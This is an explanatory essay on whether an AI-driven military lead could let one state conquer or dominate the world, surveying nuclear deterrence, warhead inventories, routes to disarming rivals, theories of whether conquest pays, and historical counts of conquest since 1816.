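# Could AI-enabled military dominance let one state conquer the world, and how would deterrence change?

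## What conquest, domination and deterrence mean

Military dominance is a state's ability to defeat or coerce other states with losses it will accept. World conquest means that one state defeats all the others by force and then governs or controls their territory. No state has done this, and since 1945 no state has conquered a major rival. Analysts usually give two reasons. Nuclear weapons let even a state that is losing badly inflict ruinous damage on the winner, and holding foreign territory against the will of its people tends to cost more than it brings in.

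Some analysts argue that a state with a large enough lead in artificial intelligence (AI) could take away its rivals' ability to retaliate, or could grow so much faster than they do that resistance would be hopeless. Most of them have in mind future systems, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Other analysts answer that nuclear weapons will remain very hard to find and destroy all at once, and that threatened states will take countermeasures.

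### Four outcomes

Much of the disagreement arises because people don't distinguish between winning a war, disarming a rival, occupying it, and dominating all states without occupying them.

Winning a war means forcing an opponent to give up whatever the two sides were fighting over. The loser may keep its government, most of its land and many of its weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition routed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign, but Saddam Hussein still ruled Iraq afterwards.

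Disarming a rival means destroying or disabling the weapons it could use to hit back, which for a nuclear power are its nuclear forces. The attacker need not land any soldiers to do this, but the victim still has a population, a bureaucracy and probably an army, which the attacker would have to defeat to take the land. Occupation begins after that and requires police, administrators and local collaborators, often for years.

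If one state dominated all others without occupying them, foreign governments would stay in place but could not refuse it anything it cared about. This may be the most important outcome for the AI debate, because it avoids the expense of occupation. Evidence about one outcome applies only partly to another. For example, a calculation that a first strike could destroy a rival's missiles helps show whether an attacker could disarm that rival, but not whether it could govern the country. Proof that occupation is ruinously expensive would not rule out domination, because the stronger state might not need to occupy anything.

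A lead of this size is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The definition concerns what the leader could do, and Bostrom treats whether the leader would do it as a separate question. The definition also doesn't specify the means, so domination might come through war, through threats or without any fighting.

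In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, distinguish two tiers of advantage that an AI-built "superweapon" might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that produce an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that damages electrical equipment), and next-generation drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance itself and could decide its rivals' fate. Examples include sensors that reveal submarines, systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops all retaliation.

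Only a strategic monopoly comes close to what Bostrom means. The boundary between the two tiers is blurry, though, because a nuclear-armed state might well use its nuclear weapons if an attack had just knocked out its power grid, banks and hospitals. The attacker would then have gained very little by staying "subnuclear". How far a state can push a nuclear-armed rival before provoking that response depends on deterrence.

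### How deterrence works

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an adversary holds back either because its objectives look too demanding or too uncertain, or because the penalties for acting outweigh the benefits. Strategists call the first mechanism deterrence by denial, which works by making an attack likely to fail, as a well-defended border does. They call the second deterrence by punishment, which works by threatening unacceptable retaliation whether or not the attack succeeds.

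A state that can no longer deny an invader victory may still be able to punish the invasion. Even if its army is hopelessly outclassed, a few dozen deliverable nuclear warheads would let it make the invasion a disaster for the invader. Much of the argument about AI and conquest is therefore about nuclear retaliation. Missile defence makes rivals nervous because interceptors, which help their owner deny an attack success, also weaken the rivals' threat of punishment.

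Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the United States and Russia as an example in the same interview. He said the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior. Even so, American leverage is limited on issues that matter enough to Moscow, because Russia can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Drawing on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, he argued that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on which side is willing to take the greater risk.

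Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as each side has it, striking first is suicidal. The number of warheads a state owns matters less than the number it could still deliver after the worst attack its enemy could mount. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming first strike, or "splendid" first strike in older usage, is a surprise counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate.

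A state can protect its missiles by hiding them, by hardening their shelters, or by firing them before the enemy's warheads land, which is called launch on warning. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, ground radars confirm the track, and leaders then have minutes to order retaliation. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that Russia and the United States require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before they authorise a launch. China appears to be building a similar system. The US Department of Defense reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.

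Launch on warning makes a disarming strike much harder, since the attacker's warheads may fall on empty silos. But it also means that a false alarm, or a deliberate deception of the sensors, could start a nuclear war. Kristensen and Korda point out that a single multiple-warhead missile can threaten missiles in up to ten silos, which adds to the pressure on leaders in a crisis to fire early.

### The weapons and who has them

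Nuclear powers spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher, and each kind poses a different problem for an attacker.

Silos are fixed underground shafts. An attacker can learn where they are, so the safety of the missiles inside depends on hardening the silos, having many of them, and being able to launch on warning of an attack. The United States keeps 400 intercontinental missiles in silos.

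Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles along roads and hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Russia and China use them, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy says this is because Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

Ballistic-missile submarines are generally the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar and the boats are very quiet. Kristensen and Korda count roughly 1,670 deployed long-range American warheads, about 970 of them on submarines. The United Kingdom relies on submarines alone and always keeps one at sea, with about 40 warheads on board.

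Bombers can disperse to other airfields, and a government can recall them after take-off, but they are vulnerable on the ground. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's long-range bombers, and the fleet fell from about 67 aircraft to about 60.

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes warheads in central storage, and the total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

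| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory | Main carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Silo and mobile missiles, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Silo missiles, submarines, bombers |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Silo and mobile missiles, submarines, bombers |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | Submarines, fighter aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | Submarines |
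| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarines |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Land-based missiles |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

These figures are rough. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, give the same world total but 3,912 deployed warheads, a hundred fewer. The deployed numbers for China and India are especially uncertain, and Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. About 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, nearly all Russian or American, are on ballistic missiles at high alert.

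For a state trying to conquer the world, the number of nuclear-armed states matters as well as the number of warheads. The United States would face eight other arsenals, some of them belonging to allies, and a disarming strike on one state would warn all the others. The smaller arsenals would be easier to destroy, but even North Korea's 60 warheads would be a lot to leave intact.

China's nuclear force is changing quickly. Its stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, which is roughly a sixth of the American stockpile and a seventh of the Russian one. But Kristensen and Korda's tables list about 475 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, against 400 American and 324 Russian. The US Department of Defense assesses that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, though most of China's warheads are probably still in storage, away from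 the missiles. Extra silos make sense for a state worried about a first strike, since an attacker has to hit all of them, including any that hold no nuclear warhead.

New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles and provided for on-site verification, according to the Vietnamese news report *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* (VietNamNet). Russia proposed keeping the main limits for a time. The United States was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

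Both countries could now expand their deployed forces without building new warheads. American silo missiles, for instance, carry one warhead each, and the United States has another 400 in storage for them. The treaty's end also stopped the data exchanges that outside estimates partly relied on, so each side now knows less about what it would have to destroy and what might survive.

### Routes to dominance

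Lalwani and Winter-Levy name three ways a state could defeat a rival's second strike. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a disarming first strike, which means pinpointing every silo, mobile launcher and submarine. It could disable the rival's nuclear command and control (the sensors, command posts and communications used to detect an attack and order a launch), so that surviving weapons never receive the order. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival's threat to retaliate was no longer credible.

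An attacker could combine methods, such as a first strike and missile defence. A first strike that destroyed nine-tenths of a large nuclear power's arsenal would fail by itself, but it would leave far fewer warheads for a missile defence to stop. Assessing each method separately can therefore understate the danger. It can also overstate the danger, because every part of a combined attack has to work on the same day, without a rehearsal against the real target.

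A fourth route is to outgrow everyone else. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that once AI and robots can do nearly all work, the leading economy could grow by tens of percent a year, and within a decade at most its output would dwarf that of the states behind it. Growth alone would not disable a missile submarine on patrol, but it could lead to dominance by paying for the other three routes. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Growth might also make other countries so dependent on the leader's goods and technology that their weapons no longer mattered, although it is hard to see why a nuclear-armed government would let itself become that dependent without a confrontation.

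### Two camps

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case for AI-enabled dominance. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As an example of a decisive technological lead, he cites the Gulf War, in which a coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but he thinks superintelligence would probably give a decisive advantage even against states that do. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and improved defences could stop whatever was left. He says a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", and that a few months might be enough in a very fast takeoff. Hendrycks and colleagues present such weapons only as possibilities, but they also take the prospect of a strategic monopoly seriously, and compare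 the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries, and propose a deterrence regime based on that threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay and the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI may bring very large economic and military advantages. But they doubt these will lead to domination while nuclear deterrence lasts, and they expect deterrence to be hard to break. An attacker would have to find every weapon at the same moment while its rivals jammed its sensors and laid decoys. It would have no margin for error, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A president would also have to risk the country on a machine's assessment that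 nothing had been missed, and Lalwani doubts any president would do that without question. They do not rule out temporary windows of vulnerability. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the Cold War. Lalwani also concedes that a sudden leap in AI "could really change the calculus", because much of their case depends on rivals having time to respond.

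## Theories of why conquest no longer pays

Winter-Levy and Lalwani base most of their case on nuclear weapons, but well before 1945 other writers argued that great powers could no longer gain by attacking each other, citing firepower and the nature of wealth in a trading economy. Each argument depends on conditions that could change, and some claims about AI are in effect predictions that they will.

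### Firepower

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, argued in *The Future of War in Its Technical Economic and Political Relations* (1899) that war had become impossible "except at the price of suicide". He meant only war between great powers, above all a war of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia. He dismissed colonial campaigns as a different matter.

Bloch's military reasoning began with the magazine rifle, which fires several shots without reloading, and with smokeless powder, which keeps the shooter hidden. Attackers have to cross open ground while defenders shoot from trenches. Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed 300 yards, and an estimate that attackers needed to outnumber defenders by eight to one. He expected both armies to dig in, separated by a belt of ground about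 a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross alive.

Since neither army could win a decisive battle, the outcome would depend on which society could hold out longer. Bloch estimated that the five powers would mobilise over ten million men and spend £4 million a day maintaining them, or £1.46 billion a year. That is more than all Europe's wars from Waterloo to 1878 had cost. With only its own wheat harvest of 1895, Germany would have been without bread for 102 days of the year. He expected famine and bankruptcy, and then revolution.

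Much of what Bloch predicted happened in the First World War. Armies on the Western Front were stuck in trenches, Germans went hungry, and revolutions brought down the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies. But governments financed more than four years of fighting, and one side won. Bloch never claimed that nobody would start a great war. A reviewer in The Spectator in November 1899 took him to mean that great wars would end if rulers and peoples understood how far the losses exceeded the gains.

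Bloch's argument faced a harder test in 1940, when Germany used tanks, aircraft and radio to defeat France in six weeks. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), accepts that defence is generally stronger than attack in modern conventional war, but he cites Germany in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967 as proof that a quick victory is sometimes possible. He says conventional deterrence weakens whenever a state thinks it has found such a chance. Bloch described the weapons of his own day accurately, but his conclusion did not hold for the next generation of weapons. His argument is therefore a weak answer to people who expect AI to transform conventional war.

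### Can a conqueror seize modern wealth?

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell accepted that a great power could win a war and asked what it would gain. He argued that wealth in an advanced economy consists largely of credit and commercial contracts. If a conqueror confiscates property, credit collapses, and because finance crosses borders, the conqueror's own banks and merchants suffer too. If the conqueror respects property, the wealth stays with the people who already had it. Angell compared conquest to multiplying a number by *x* and then dividing by *x*. He wrote that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German obtained a single mark's worth of Alsatian property.

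Angell also drew evidence from the bond market. Belgian 3 per cent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82, while Norwegian 3½ per cents stood at 102 and Russian ones at 81. Investors evidently didn't think a country needed a great army to be prosperous. As the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out, people often misremember Angell as saying that war was impossible, when he said it was irrational.

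The bond prices are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show that small states could prosper in peacetime, not that they were safe from conquest. Germany overran Belgium in 1914 and both Belgium and Norway in 1940. Angell also treated private property as the main thing a conqueror could gain, but a conqueror can let owners keep their property and still tax the population, requisition goods, conscript workers and make the local central bank cover the costs.

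In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied the German occupations of western Europe in both world wars, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from modern industrial societies. Such societies produce far more than their people need to survive, so there is a large surplus to take. They also have railways, police forces and tax offices that a fairly small occupying force can take over. Most people won't risk resisting unless they expect others to join them, and repression makes resistance hard to organise. Nazi Germany charged France "occupation costs" far above what its garrison needed, and most French officials and firms kept working.

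Liberman's finding undermines Angell's claim that a conqueror can't hold on to industrial wealth. But it doesn't show that the wars were worth fighting. The profit from running an occupied territory excludes what the conqueror spends and loses in winning it and in facing the enemies that the conquest creates, and Germany and Japan ended up losing everything they had taken.

Stephen Brooks replied in a 1999 article and in his book *Producing Security* (2005) that the world economy had changed since Liberman's main cases. Multinational firms now spread production over many countries, so an invader who seizes one gets only some of the stages of making a product. Foreign investors may also stay away from conquered territory. And an occupier can force people to dig coal more easily than it can force them to invent things, particularly if it censors communications and the best engineers emigrate.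 Brooks thought these changes applied mainly to the richest economies, so a conqueror could still profit from an oilfield.

Automated production could restore some of the gains from conquest. Jervis notes that a victor needs a high degree of civilian cooperation to reach many of its goals. But a strike can't shut down a factory that runs without workers, and an occupier with advanced AI could use its own software in place of local engineers. Robot guards might also make occupation cheaper. These are inferences, since no occupier has yet taken over a highly automated economy.

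Automation may have only a limited effect on whether conquering industry pays. The owners of an automated plant can erase its software or lock its machines before they leave. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch firm ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. The conqueror would still need spare parts and materials from abroad. A state whose AI could run captured factories could also presumably build its own at home without a war. It could not make more land or mineral deposits, though, and these would become more valuable if machines made labour abundant. Automation may therefore do more to revive conquest for resources than conquest for industry.

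### Nuclear retaliation

The nuclear argument is that retaliation would do so much damage that conquest would not be worthwhile, whatever the conqueror could extract. Bernard Brodie's *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) made this argument within a year of Hiroshima. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, had called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie pointed out that this was true only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. An aggressor that did fear it would know that even in victory it would suffer more physical destruction than any defeated nation ever had. No victory would be worth that, even one guaranteed in advance. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them.

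He added that retaliation need not be certain to deter. A good chance of it, or even a belief that there is a good chance, is enough. He also didn't think it mattered much if one side had more bombs. But he listed situations in which the aggressor would have little to fear, starting with a monopoly of the bomb. He thought a secret monopoly, gained by cheating on a disarmament agreement, would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable. He also warned that one power might gain an enormous lead through better aircraft and rockets, and that a single bomb on a capital could throw a country's resistance into confusion. Some of today's proposed routes to AI dominance closely resemble these exceptions.

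Robert Jervis gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), which opens with the claim that "No one can win an all-out nuclear war." His 1988 article says a state can win by ending a war better off than it began, or by ending it better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid fighting. Britain and France won the Second World War only in the second sense, because defeat by the Nazis would have been worse. No state could win an all-out nuclear war in either sense. In earlier wars leaders could stop when the losses became unbearable, but nuclear weapons could destroy both countries within hours or days, before anyone had negotiated.

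The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons neither created the basic stability of the long peace nor seriously threatened it. He thought the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter another, and compared the prospects of conventional and nuclear war to jumping from the fifth floor and the fiftieth. Jervis replied that most people in the defeated countries survived that war and many went on to prosper, and that the Soviet Union may have considered its gains worth the losses. He argued that with conventional weapons one side can at least hope to gain, and he expected states without nuclear weapons to put great effort into finding ways to win with fewer losses.

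If Mueller is right, a state that could neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces would still have little desire for a major war, but if Jervis is right, it would again have reason to seek a victory without heavy losses, and AI might make one possible.

### The odds an attacker needs

The nuclear argument can be put as an inequality. Suppose that an attack either succeeds completely, with probability *p*, or fails and brings nuclear retaliation. Let *V* be the value of the conquest after paying for the fighting and the occupation, and let *L* be the loss from retaliation. If staying at peace counts as zero, the attack pays only when

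*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*V* + *L*).

When *L* equals *V*, the attacker needs better than even odds. When *L* is 20 times *V*, the threshold is 20/21, so the attacker must be more than 95 per cent sure of complete success. When *L* is 100 times *V*, the threshold is 100/101, or just over 99 per cent, so even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation makes the attack a bad bet. This is why Brodie could say that retaliation need not be certain.

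World conquest is harder still. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disarming each of eight nuclear-armed rivals, and the chances are independent, it has only a 92 per cent chance of disarming all eight. To reach 99 per cent overall, it would need about 99.9 per cent against each. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a flaw in one sensor system could spoil every attack at once.

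The claimed advantages of AI affect different terms.

| Claimed advantage | Term | Effect if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers | *p* | A first strike is more likely to destroy every weapon |
| Attacks on nuclear command and control | *p* | Surviving weapons are less likely to receive a launch order |
| Missile defence | *p* and *L* | Fewer surviving warheads arrive, perhaps none |
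| Dispersed industry that robots can rebuild | *L* | The economy recovers sooner, though the dead do not |
| Robot police and administrators | *V* | Occupation costs less |
| Automated mines and factories | *V* | The conqueror depends less on local workers |

Changes in *V*, the value of conquest, make little difference to the threshold for *p*. If *L* is 100 times *V*, doubling *V* lowers the threshold only from 99 to 98 per cent, and even a tenfold increase lowers it only to 91 per cent. Cheaper occupation and automated factories might matter a great deal against a country without nuclear weapons, but against a nuclear power the attacker still needs a very high *p* or a much smaller *L*. Rapid economic growth could pay for the other routes to dominance, but a country growing that fast has less need for other countries' territory and more to lose.

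The inequality simplifies the decision in three important ways. *L* is a range of possible losses, because retaliation with one warhead is far less destructive than retaliation with 500. A ruler who fears a future attack may value peace at less than zero, so preventive motives lower the threshold. The decision also depends on the ruler's estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. An AI system that gave a president unjustified confidence could lead to war as easily as one that really had found every submarine.

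The ruler's values matter as well. If nearly all the loss in a war is civilian, and a dictator gives civilian deaths a tenth of their weight, an *L* of 100*V* becomes an effective 10*V* and the threshold falls from 99 to 91 per cent. If he gives them a hundredth, he needs only even odds. Brodie doubted that totalitarian states would accept the loss of their cities much more readily than democracies, because no government would take atomic attack lightly. He worried more about irresponsible or desperate men coming to power, and hoped that their military supporters, at least, would see that aggression could not succeed without heavy losses. Jervis thought Hitler exceptional in his willingness to risk an enormously destructive war for domination, and argued that neither theory nor policy should centre on such a figure. That is reasonable for ordinary diplomacy, but less reassuring if a decisive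 advantage ever became available, because one such ruler would then be enough to start a war of conquest.

### How secure is the second strike?

Jervis's conclusion requires both sides to have a secure second strike, and historians now know that Soviet leaders were less sure of theirs than he supposed. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a reassessment of his 1989 book thirty years on, introduced by Francis Gavin, the nuclear policy adviser Austin Long wrote that mutual vulnerability can come and go. In the 1980s, when the Soviet Union had thousands of strategic warheads, a senior adviser to its defence ministry estimated that its land-based missile forces could hit 80 targets in retaliation. Planners thought they needed to hit 200.

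Long traced much of the Soviet anxiety to computing. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, said that small children in America played with computers while his ministry didn't have one in every office, and that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American weapons for a generation or two. The American lead in computing is probably the closest Cold War parallel to a lead in AI. The Soviet Union was already spending perhaps 16 to 25 per cent of its output on the competition, while the United States spent at most 7 or 8 per cent. The Soviet Union responded partly by building Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that could permit a nuclear launch without further orders once leaders had switched it on.

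Charles Glaser, another contributor, argued that retaliation still has the advantage because thermonuclear weapons are enormously destructive and a wealthy state can afford thousands of them and make many mobile. To wreck a society, a retaliator needs to hit between tens and a few hundred targets. If it has 10,000 warheads and needs 100 to arrive, an attacker must stop more than 99 per cent of them. Glaser accepted that good enough technology could overcome these advantages. He also cited two critics of Jervis, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that technology is making nuclear forces easier to attack but concede that rich countries can still protect theirs at considerable cost and effort.

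In his response, Jervis conceded that he had assumed both superpowers could easily keep secure forces, and that this was untrue of at least the Soviet Union. American leaders had also tried harder to escape mutual vulnerability than he had realised. But he maintained that leaders on both sides behaved as though all-out war would be a disaster. American planners could not safely assume that their own sensors and weapons would work as designed and that Soviet ones would fail. So the evidence suggests that a technological lead can frighten the weaker side long before it tempts the stronger side to attack, and Perimetr shows that this fear is dangerous too.

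### Smaller wars under a nuclear stalemate

Even a secure second strike does not rule out smaller wars. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what strategists now call the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a conventional one. Glaser stresses that a less dangerous nuclear stalemate deters conventional war less than a more dangerous one does, but may still deter it more than if there were no nuclear weapons.

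Jervis lists conflicts that nuclear weapons did not prevent. Vietnam conquered Cambodia, China attacked Vietnam, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights in 1973. India and Pakistan have clashed repeatedly since their nuclear tests in 1998. Nina Tannenwald notes in Gavin's roundtable that some scholars say nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan to challenge India over Kashmir, while others point out that Pakistan has won no territory there.

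A state with superior AI-enabled conventional forces might therefore try to expand in small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war to its rivals. Jervis's objection was that the chance of escalation never falls to zero, and by the inequality even a small chance can make a step not worth taking. Suppose one step yields a tenth of *V* while nuclear war would still mean a loss of 100*V*. The step is worth taking only if the chance of escalation is below about one in a thousand. Few leaders could be that sure while fighting a nuclear power over something it valued. They might be much surer when attacking a weak state with no nuclear protector, which is where the paradox leaves the most room for conquest. How much risk rivals would run for such a state depends on the balance of resolve.

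### Offence and defence

Bloch's estimate of eight attackers to one defender was an early attempt to measure what scholars now call the offence-defence balance. Jervis built a general theory around this balance in his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". The security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so even states that want only security arm against each other. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two things.

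In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis argued that two things determine how much one state's efforts to protect itself threaten others. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. This depends on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and on whether, with its existing forces, it does better to strike first or to wait. The second is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If attack has the advantage and states can't tell them apart, even peaceful states have reason to arm quickly and strike early. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone when defence has the advantage and defensive weapons are easy to recognise.

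Nuclear weapons fit the theory awkwardly because a secure retaliatory force can't shield a population, yet it protects its owner much as a strong defence would. Sensors that could expose submarines would therefore shift the balance towards attack, even if a state bought them to protect its own fleet. Much AI is similarly ambiguous, since software that tracks incoming missiles may also help to track a rival's launchers.

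Critics doubt that anyone can measure the offense-defense balance well enough to use it. Jack Levy complained in 1984 that scholars defined it in incompatible ways. Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed in 1998 to define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. But this ratio depends on geography, the skill of both armies and how much territory the attacker wants. Stephen Biddle argued in 2001 that how armies use their forces explains results better than technology does. In 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany but lost, largely because the Germans concentrated theirs and the French high command reacted too slowly.

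States also act on beliefs about the balance that can be badly wrong. The general staffs of 1914 planned quick offensives fifteen years after Bloch had published his figures.

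## The historical record of conquest and of the American nuclear monopoly

If conquest no longer benefits the conqueror, states should attempt it less often. Political scientists who have counted conquests agree that states now rarely annex other states entirely, but they disagree about smaller seizures of territory and about what caused the decline.

### Counting conquests

In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) counts the deaths of states. By her definition, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. Her full list covers 207 states from 1816 to 2000, of which 66 died, 50 of them violently.

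These counts depend on who qualifies as a state. For the years before 1920, the standard list in political science includes only states that had diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, which leaves out many of the places Europeans conquered. Fazal uses a looser test. She notes that Britain signed treaties with Punjab, Sindh and Nagpur but never opened missions there, and that this slight often came before an invasion.

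Her definition also covers some occupations without annexation, so the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq count as violent state deaths. About half of the states that died violently later came back, and nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did.

Mark Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, examined how often wars over territory ended with land changing hands. The norm is that states should not use force to alter the boundaries between them. About four-fifths of territorial wars led to a transfer of land from 1648 to 1945, compared with 12 of 40 from 1946 to 2000. He found no major successful land grab after Morocco moved into Western Sahara in the mid-1970s.

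Dan Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, thinks that earlier studies missed most of the small cases. He counts all attempts to take and keep territory, successful or not, even if the target is an empty island and nobody fires a shot. By this count, attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than scholars had realised. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and then tried to avoid a war, a tactic strategists call a fait accompli. Altman has since extended his data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his new book. The longer period includes Russia's 2022 invasion of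 Ukraine, which RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes as an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire country.

Zacher and Altman disagree less than they seem to. When The Economist removed small islands and unpopulated areas from Altman's data, violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year after the First World War to almost none. Whether conquest has nearly vanished therefore depends on whether seizures of such places count. Only the large cases matter for world conquest, and even in the age of empires these were small compared with the whole world. The Economist reports that in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940, perhaps 1 per cent of the world's population changed rulers through conquest.

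Altman found in earlier work that between 1918 and 2016, states gained territory 112 times by fait accompli but only 13 times by openly threatening the owner. Governments seem very reluctant to hand over land on demand, even to stronger neighbours. A state that hoped to dominate the world without fighting would need its threats to work much better than these did.

### Why nuclear weapons are only part of the explanation

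Conquest declined sharply just after Hiroshima, but so much else changed in 1945 that the timing alone does not show the bomb was the cause. Fazal lists the horror of the war, the rivalry of two superpowers that were content to install friendly governments without moving borders, and the growth of trade, which let countries buy resources they might once have seized. She gives most weight to the norm against conquest, which the United States wrote into the UN Charter. In her book *State Death*, she argues that American support for this norm largely prevented violent takeovers after 1945, especially of buffer states lying between two rivals, which had been the most likely to be taken over.

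The norm against conquest also began to develop before nuclear weapons existed. The League of Nations covenant of 1919 and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 were attempts to outlaw conquest or war. In *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, Kerry Goettlich (2025) finds that imperial powers already observed limits on conquest in the nineteenth century.

Conquest also declined among states that had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear protector. Most of the African states that became independent around 1960 were weak, yet hardly any have lost their independence to a neighbour. Douglas Lemke has compiled data since 1810 on "territorial contenders", groups that control territory whether or not other states recognise them. A review of his book by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes that the post-1945 norm of sovereignty appears to have lowered death rates more for these contenders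 than for recognised states. Nuclear deterrence does not seem to explain either pattern.

Nobody has conquered a nuclear-armed state, but that alone is weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent conquest. The nine nuclear-armed states have had the bomb for about 500 state-years in all, including 81 for the United States and 20 for North Korea. Other states have accumulated roughly 11,000 state-years since 1945. If ten of them were conquered, which is probably a generous count, their risk was a little under one in a thousand per year. At that rate, we would expect about half a conquest in 500 state-years, so zero conquests would be unsurprising even if nuclear weapons protected nobody. The comparison is crude, because the great powers would have been hard to conquer even without nuclear weapons, while Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built their bombs because they had dangerous enemies.

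Altman doubts that the norm did much either. If states were obeying a rule against taking territory, small seizures should have declined along with large ones, and they didn't. He concludes that the risk of war holds states back, and that conquest declined because war did. Joseph O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, also focuses on war rather than territory, but he attributes the change to war losing its legitimacy. Nuclear weapons could still be part of the explanation, as one reason great powers fear war. This claim is narrower than saying they ended conquest, but it concerns great powers, the cases that matter most for world conquest.

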